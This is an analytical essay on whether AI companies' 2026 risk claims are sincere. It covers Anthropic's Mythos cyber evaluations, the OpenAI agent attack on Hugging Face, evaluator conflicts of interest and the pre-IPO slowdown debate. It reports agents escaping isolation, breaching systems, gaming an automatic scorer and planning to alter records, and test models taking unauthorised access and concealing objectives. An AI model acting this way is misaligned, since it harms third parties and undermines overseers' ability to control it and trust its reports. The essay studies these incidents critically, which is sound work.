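The blackmail result is the hardest to classify because it embarrassed Anthropic but also attracted publicity and made the model sound cunning. The break-ins are a clearer case because, although they show skill, they also show that Anthropic lost control of its own tests, and it could face claims from the victims. However, Anthropic disclosed them in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders had begun looking for similar incidents by then, and a company loses less by disclosing first if it expects to be found out. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that Anthropic reports failures that others might discover, but weaker evidence that it reports failures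 that nobody else could discover.

The "Critical" rating advertises Astra's abilities to governments and security firms. Unlike an ordinary advertisement, it also obliges OpenAI to take costly precautions and limit who can use those abilities, so it is probably sincere. But the rating covers only what the model can do, not whether OpenAI's precautions are good enough.

### Sorting the bias by claim

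The two opposite charges against AI companies may be compatible, because companies may gain both by overstating what their models can do and by understating how far their safeguards fall short.

Suppose an attacker who gets past a model's safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the safeguards fail 10 per cent of the time. The real risk for each attempt is 5 per cent. If the company puts those figures at 60 per cent and 2 per cent, it implies a risk of 1.2 per cent, which understates the danger by about three-quarters even though the company has exaggerated the model's power.

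The proposal needs refinement, because a company doesn't always gain by making its model sound powerful. Suppose its rules require a six-month delay for any model that scores 70 or more on a test of dangerous skills. If a new model scores 71, the company has a strong reason to find fault with the test. A company also has different interests when it makes claims about rivals or the distant future.

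| What the company says | What it could gain | Likely error in the danger it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Our model is extremely capable | Customers and investment | Too high |
| Our model is just below the level that requires restrictions | An earlier or wider release | Too low |
| Our safeguards work | Trust from customers and regulators | Too low |
| Freely available models are dangerous | Rules that burden competitors | Too high |
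| AI could one day cause extinction | Attention, but also alarm and stricter laws | Unclear |

The evidence only partly fits this account. The employees' reports of rushed tests support the suspicion about safeguards, but Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins counts against it. OpenAI placed Astra in the category that brings the most restrictions, which counts against the suspicion about thresholds.

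Researchers could test the charge by collecting 100 cases in which a company's published estimate of how often its safeguards fail differed from what independent testers later measured. If the company is merely imprecise, its estimates should be too low about as often as too high. If 65 or more were too low, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce such a result only about twice in 1,000 tries. Internal documents showing that staff privately gave the same estimates the company published would be evidence against insincerity, but not against wishful thinking.

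Safety advocates would have to accept a result that went against them, instead of treating published failures as marketing and missing ones as concealment.

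## Outside checks on company claims about Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack

In 2026, outside experts examined two prominent accounts that AI companies had given of their own models. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to release it to the public. In July, OpenAI admitted that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.)

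### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic wrote in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences could be severe. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

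Saying that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post on the website of the security company Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) told security specialists to look past the marketing to the new burdens the model would bring. Anthropic's plans give some support to the suspicion that its warning also served as marketing. Once the partners had used up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. By October the company was offering a later version of Mythos to approved security professionals.

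The restriction also cost Anthropic ordinary sales of its strongest model. The company promised up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The donations are stronger evidence of sincerity, because credits cost Anthropic less than their face value.

Outsiders could check some of the claims from the start. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The programs' maintainers have since patched both, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real.

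Anthropic could not safely describe the unfixed flaws, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a longer text. When the company later releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the same text in April. A hash can't show that a flaw is serious, though, and Anthropic could quietly leave the disappointing ones unexplained. Readers can check for this by counting how many of the hashes it eventually explains.

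### What the AI Security Institute found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had early access to Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the institute's task as finding out whether the model was a real step change, rather than judging Anthropic's motives.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It solved more than 85 per cent at an easier level, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that rival models scored about as well there.

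The institute also tested models with simulated attacks on whole company networks. One simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and finishing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The institute warned against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck on the ordinary computers before it reached the industrial ones.

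A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's finding that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of how often a model can do the task. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the April and May versions were equally good, a gap as large as 3 successes versus 6 would still occur more than a third of the time.

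The tests could also understate or overstate the models' abilities. Scores were still rising when the models reached the institute's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power might do better. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access, and that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

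| Anthropic's claim | Outside evidence by May |
|---|---|
| AI can surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws | Partly supports it. The expert scores were high, but the institute published no human scores for comparison. |
| The model needs almost no human steering | Supports it on test networks, after people had given the model a target and access. |
| The model found thousands of serious flaws | Covers only the published examples, which maintainers patched. The institute did not test the total. |
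| Similar abilities will soon spread | Supports it for other large AI companies. GPT-5.5 equalled the April result. |
| The consequences could be severe | Leaves it open, since the tests included no defended networks. |

Gary Marcus objected that the model's progress was near the existing trend. Whether he was right depends partly on which trend is used. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or roughly tripling each year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about a sixfold increase each year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, but could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Marcus's description fits the easier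 challenges well, because rivals scored about the same on them.

His objection counts against Anthropic's word "leap" more than against its warning. A model that follows a steep trend can still break into a hospital's network. If Mythos Preview was ordinary progress, competitors would also catch up with it quickly, as Anthropic had predicted.

Readers can judge the claims the institute tested by its results, so Anthropic's motives matter mainly for the company's other claims, such as those about the total number of flaws and the danger to defended networks.

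### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was running many agents through ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skill, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The company had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions, began exchanging messages and attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August and summarised them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, published a review that OpenAI had requested. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files,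 and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The three investigators worked together on the same records, so their work counts as one outside review, although news reports often name both organisations.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | May to late July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Records | Its own systems | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, which OpenAI supplied |
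| Main model in the attack | In OpenAI's possession, though it said its researchers could not query it | No access |
| Safeguards, extent of the breach and planned fixes | Covered | Outside the agreed scope |
| Control over the text | Full | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days at its offices. They found gaps in the data, and the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. The first batch contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI staff had selected by looking for signs of intrusion, so the investigators depended on the company's judgement of what was relevant. The later batch came from a simple search for every agent that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over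 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, which gives readers a reason to trust the selection without having to trust OpenAI.

OpenAI and the investigators agree on the main events. Both found that an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and that impossible tasks led the agents to cheat. OpenAI reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

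The two accounts of why the agents attacked differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI gives the milder explanation first, that a main reason was to look up solutions online, and then says that many agents kept attacking after they had the answers because they were worried about the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the right answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

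Critics have exaggerated too. Common Dreams, summarising an article in *The Guardian*, wrote that the agents took steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. But whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent plan to alter the record of its actions, its stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer. This is still alarming, but it is a different finding from deliberate deception of human supervisors.

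### What the outsiders could not verify

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. They could not examine the earlier misbehaviour that OpenAI says began in May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used, and the investigators noted this in the text. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents. The investigators describe those instructions only in outline, saying that OpenAI told the agents to solve each task in the intended way and that any other method would count as a failure.

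They also had more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, which produced more than a thousand pages. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied to them. They openly acknowledged these problems, which are a reason for somewhat less confidence in the details.

The gaps matter most for judging a charge by Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. In the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. She adds that talk of rogue machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models sound powerful.

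The motive she describes is plausible, but the agents' reasoning and OpenAI's poor precautions could both have contributed to the attack, so evidence for one doesn't refute the other. An outsider would need to examine the safeguards to test her claim about engineering. METR and Redwood confirmed how capable the agents were, but their agreement excluded the safeguards, so they could not assess how careless the company had been.

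The best evidence on that question comes from OpenAI's admissions. The company says one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but that the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know what that activity meant. It did not discover that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week after the attack. These statements go against OpenAI's interest and support part of what Khlaaf says.

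It is less clear how much credit OpenAI deserves for candour. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish this much or to give outsiders access. But Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret. Hugging Face later published its own technical account, with evidence from its systems that OpenAI could not edit. That account is a second source on what happened at Hugging Face, but not on what OpenAI's staff knew.

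### The evaluators' own interests

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they did receive free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They probably have a larger interest in future access, because a company may not share its next model with an evaluator who embarrasses it.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe other pressures in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, an article for Tech Policy Press. They warn that many evaluators are small and depend on fees from the companies they assess, and that some of the evaluators' staff may still own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. As a historical example, they cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

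Evaluators have begun to write rules against such conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. He says they don't cover recent employment at the company being evaluated, past consulting work or pending job offers, and that they allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Anyone can check those objections against the published rules. He also argues that the rules can't stop evaluators from softening a report to get future access. That is harder to check, because a favourable report may be accurate.

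Other critics suspect the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI catastrophe. A METR researcher might therefore want to please OpenAI or to alarm the public, and nobody has shown which motive is stronger.

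Readers can correct for a conflict of interest more easily when the people who have it describe it precisely. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July, includes a detailed conflict-of-interest statement made under the rules of RAND, an American research institute. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies, and two of them founded it. They name the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, including auditing protocols and standards for security testing. They also disclose that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop used for the paper's rankings. A fourth author makes a similar disclosure about his start-up.

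That statement lets a reader discount some findings more than others. Experts ranked auditing protocols seventh in importance and testing standards second in cost-effectiveness, and both rankings deserve more suspicion than the call for a national deterrence strategy, which ranked first in importance. RAND also gave the statement to the peer reviewers and asked them whether the methods could have favoured the authors with something to gain. But the authors don't discuss the interests of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that employs another author.

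### An experiment with factory auditors

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested the effect of removing most of the conflict. The state required heavily polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

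The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

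A rough calculation shows how much more reliable their reports were. Of 100 factories under the old system, 41 met the limit but 93 passed the audit, so at least 52 of the passes were false. A factory that passed had only a 44 per cent chance of complying, compared with 41 per cent for a factory picked at random. If the new system removed 80 per cent of the false passes, about 10 would remain, and a factory that passed would have an 80 per cent chance of complying.

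The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might not have helped much if nobody had repeated the measurements.

### Choosing evaluators for AI companies

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes their pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they will have or who they will report to. If each company picks and pays its own evaluator, the system will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

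The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh reports that Conrad Stosz, a former head of the American government's centre for AI standards, complained in September that the companies aren't asking for more government oversight and want to set the audit criteria and select the evaluators themselves.

Stosz also has a stake. He is head of governance at Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. With many others, he co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rigorous outside assessment of AI companies. More auditing could bring Transluce work, but complaining about the likely customers could lose it some. His argument doesn't depend on his honesty, since the danger exists even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. A company that must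 accept whichever one a regulator assigns has a 20 per cent chance of passing, while a company that can hire all five in private and publish only the most favourable report has a 67 per cent chance.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed outside evaluators in their offices, as Dario Amodei proposed in a September essay. Embedded evaluators could see much more than METR and Redwood did in six days, including warning signs before an accident. But people who spend months in one company may grow friendly with its staff, and they would depend on the company for continued access. Gujarat's reform addressed both problems by assigning auditors at random.

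Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. METR and Redwood relied on long conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. CNBC reports that OpenAI later dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but if other employees believe the two men, embedded evaluators will learn less.

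The Gujarat system would be hard to copy in full. Its auditors measured smoke against a legal limit, and AI has no comparable one. Researchers also told NPR that test results often fail to predict how models behave elsewhere. Few organisations can evaluate AI models, so a lottery would have few evaluators to draw from. Companies could still pay into a common fund that someone else distributes, and a second team could repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests. Heidy Khlaaf rejects the objection that giving outside evaluators access would expose trade secrets. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she notes that outside assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets.

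Some legislators want governments to set the rules for outside assessments. In September, MLex (2026) described two California bills. One would create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the other would create a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A register would keep out some unsuitable auditors, but a company could still choose whichever registered auditor suited it best.

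AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by underestimating it. Koivula and Tlaie recount a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. But an insurer has less reason to look for an AI fault that could kill millions of people than for a faulty boiler, because neither it nor the AI company could pay the full damages.

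## The September 2026 calls to slow AI before stock market listings

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that the industry should slow down. Three months earlier, two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had begun preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics suspected that the calls to slow down were meant to help sell the shares.

### From the first filings to Anthropic's listing

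Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document American regulators review before a company can list. OpenAI announced a similar step early that month. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) noted that within the same fortnight both companies published warnings about the speed of AI progress and released their most powerful models yet.

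Anthropic and OpenAI both suggested slowing down, but only together with others. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic proposed a temporary halt to the most advanced development, provided that no competitor used it to get ahead. OpenAI raised the idea of an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". It had been asking for an international AI authority since 2023, before the year it planned to list.

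The September dispute began when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. The State of AI quotes Hubinger as also admitting that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

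On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay. Within days Altman had put off OpenAI's listing until 2027, calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

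The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and paused other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

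Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors had paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50. OpenAI has not listed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

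### "This wave of PR"

Andrew Ng, who had accused companies of promoting extinction fears in 2023, told Bloomberg TV that "this wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes". Asianet Newsable also quotes Steve Eisman, an investor known for profiting from the 2008 financial crisis. He said AI companies had realised that there were "no moats around their business whatsoever", meaning nothing stopped rivals from taking their customers. He also said "they're trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Gary Marcus had made his remark about "pre-IPO marketing" in June, and he thought the companies were trying "to address public backlash".

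These critics describe different plans. Eisman's depends on the public being frightened enough to demand new laws, while Marcus's depends on the public feeling calmer because the companies sound responsible. Serazio focuses on investors and customers, who may conclude that a technology able to end civilisation can also do everyday tasks such as handling their email. He adds that the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, so his account allows for the speakers being completely sincere.

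Eisman's premise about competition has support. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024, and that freely downloadable models trail the closed ones by only about four months. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want protection from competitors, whether or not AI is dangerous.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, replied that warnings from AI company employees would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because politicians were already using them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed to grow fast enough to justify their valuations.

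Whether he is right depends on how much the warnings raise a company's valuation and how much they raise the chance of a compulsory pause, and nobody has measured either effect. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and its warnings persuade investors that it is worth 5 per cent more, a gain of $75 billion. If the warnings also raise the chance of a pause by 10 percentage points, and a pause would halve the company's value, the expected loss is also $75 billion. The company would gain overall only if the warnings raised the chance of a pause by less than that.

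The share price doesn't show whether the warnings were marketing either. The valuation people expected for Anthropic fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as Kantrowitz might have predicted, but the company's quarterly growth also slowed from 145 to 45 per cent. On its first day of trading, the value returned to about $2 trillion. Investors may have bought because of the warnings, in spite of them, or without thinking about them. Even if the warnings had clearly lowered the value, they could still have been meant as marketing, because a company can misjudge what will sell.

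### What the other speakers stand to gain

People who reject a slowdown have stakes as well, and so do people who resign and speak out.

| Speaker | What he gains if people believe him | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, against a broad slowdown | Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and it has invested in Anthropic | A serious accident could bring the restrictions he opposes |
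| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, against a coordinated slowdown | Meta is developing its own models and raising money for data centres | Meta could catch up if only the leading companies slowed down |
| Jacob Coxon, who resigned | Attention, and perhaps a book deal or a job with a campaign group | Lost pay and shares, and fewer openings at AI companies |
| Evan Hubinger, who stayed | More support for his work on alignment | Any shares he holds could fall if investors took fright |

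Kantrowitz points out the rewards for whistleblowers but adds that they don't invalidate the warnings. Coxon's losses are easier to establish than his rewards. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares he could have kept by staying longer and saying nothing. The Tech Portal reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading. Coxon would have known that a listing was likely, though not what the shares would sell for. His departure is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, though not that he is right.

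Huang and Zuckerberg also gave reasons. Huang said that safety is "an engineering problem, not a legal one" and that companies can move fast and still pause when a system isn't safe. OpenAI's September pause partly supports him, but the company had failed to stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face two months earlier.

Zuckerberg said that competition and liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. But Anthropic warns in its registration statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company that caused that much harm probably couldn't pay the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make it careful.

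### What Anthropic told investors

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in Anthropic's offering can sue if its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains a false statement, or leaves something out, on a point that matters to investors. The company, its directors, the executives who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares can all be liable. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, whereas someone who feels misled by an essay like Amodei's usually has to prove much more.

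The law therefore penalizes false statements but gives companies little reason to leave out doubtful dangers. Investors have a case if Anthropic omits a danger that later makes its shares collapse, but nobody sues over a listed danger that never arrives. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Even so, Anthropic's list is long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

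Anthropic's filing warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company had almost no choice about including this warning, although it sounds like an admission against interest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and a filing that ignored the subject would have been hard to defend in court. Suppose the lawyers would have included the warning 95 per cent of the time if executives privately thought the danger serious, and 80 per cent of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so the warning adds little to the evidence from Amodei's earlier statements.

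The filing is also cautiously worded. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, Anthropic writes there that researchers and policymakers have warned of such outcomes. Nolan adds that the company acknowledges the same concern "within our organization". People do have these concerns, justified or not, so Anthropic runs little legal risk by reporting them. A few weeks earlier, Hubinger had written much more bluntly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

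Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the extinction risk seriously, reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and complains that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound normal. Mills, by contrast, calls the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Both descriptions are fair, because the filing is very grim for a prospectus but rather mild by Anthropic's standards.

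Its specific statements tell a reader more:

- Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
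- Anthropic can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will recognise every ability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
- Safety measures could make Anthropic's models improve more slowly than those of competitors that take fewer precautions, as Yeni Şafak reports.

Anthropic also says in the filing that it found no evidence that the models in the security tests were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. This claim serves the company's interests, so readers would have good reason to discount it in a blog post. It deserves somewhat more trust in a registration statement because investors could sue if internal records contradicted it.

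Anthropic can still advertise in a legal document. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the filing suggests that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the risks it lists because its approach is different "from that of a typical company".

### Comparing the explanations

The critics and defenders have offered several explanations for the autumn warnings. Each leads us to expect different behaviour.

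| Explanation | Pauses | Delayed products | Binding rules | People who give up equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Much talk, little stopping | Few, because the aim is to sell | Praise in general terms | None expected |
| A barrier to rivals | Only if rivals must stop too | Few, unless rivals' products are delayed as well | Strong support for rules that small or open-source developers can't afford | None expected |
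| Protection against liability | After an accident | When tests have put a fault on record | Support for rules that give obedient companies a legal defence | None expected, and lawyers would discourage frank talk |
| Sincere alarm | Some, even alone and at a cost | When tests go badly | Support for rules that bind the company itself | Some |

Mixed motives can explain almost any behaviour unless someone specifies what they are. One testable version is that many leaders and employees are alarmed, but their companies act on that alarm only when doing so doesn't hurt them too much or help competitors too much. If so, we should expect short or conditional pauses, delays after bad test results, support for mild rules and a few resignations. Samrat X and Sharma describe a looser version, in which the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public about a danger that is nevertheless real.

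**Calls for everyone to slow down together** fit every explanation except protection against liability, to which they have little relevance. An advertiser loses nothing by making them, they restrain rivals, and a sincerely worried executive would also fear that a careless competitor would overtake him. According to Mowshowitz, the registration statement makes clear that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the whole industry does. This disappoints people who want Anthropic to stop, but it doesn't show why the company wants others to stop too.

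OpenAI's pause and the shelved model are better evidence because they may be **costly signals**, actions that would be expensive for someone who did not hold the stated belief. A company that only wanted to sound dangerous could have published an alarming report on GPT-6.1 Astra and released the model anyway.

Suppose the four explanations in the table start out equally likely. The chance that OpenAI would shelve the model might be 5 per cent if the warnings were advertising, 5 per cent if they were a barrier to rivals, 30 per cent if the company feared liability and 40 per cent if it was sincerely alarmed. After learning that OpenAI had shelved the model, we would put the probability of advertising at about 6 per cent, a barrier to rivals at 6 per cent, fear of liability at 38 per cent and sincere alarm at 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision can be strong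 evidence against two explanations while barely helping us choose between the other two.

OpenAI may also have held the model back because it was a poor product. Customers don't want an agent that enters systems without permission, so even a company with no fear of extinction might have made the same decision. The decision also came soon after embarrassing incidents, which fits the liability explanation. It is good evidence that OpenAI took a particular fault seriously, but weaker evidence about what its leaders think of superintelligence.

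OpenAI's postponed listing is little evidence of Altman's motives. He may have wanted to avoid pressure from shareholders during a dangerous period. But in June, more than two months before Coxon resigned, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI was considering the same delay to get a higher valuation. Yeni Şafak gives a third reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

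Eisman's theory should be strongest on **support for binding rules**, but the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic has backed some legislation, including a bill that would let regulators block a model in extreme cases. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on an effective altruism forum, says the company has opposed enforcement before harm occurs, mandatory safety plans and independent agencies. It also accuses Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, would hurt small companies.

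The post offers this as evidence that Anthropic's concern about extinction is not genuine. If the post's account is accurate, it also counts against the barrier explanation, because a company that wanted costly rules to keep out small competitors would have welcomed mandatory plans and had no reason to complain that a law was hard on small firms. Opposing strict rules while supporting mild ones best fits the mixture explanation, but it also fits the advertising explanation.

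Fear of liability does not explain employees' frank statements well. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence could help the plaintiffs prove that it acted knowingly. A company mainly worried about lawsuits would have asked him to keep quiet. Fear of liability explains the registration statement well, because a warning there protects Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits, but it is a poor explanation for the posts and the essay.

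His statement doesn't fit the advertising explanation well either, since companies rarely advertise by admitting that they can't yet control their next product. Coxon's resignation is compatible with all the explanations, because a researcher can be sincere while his former employer uses his fears for publicity.

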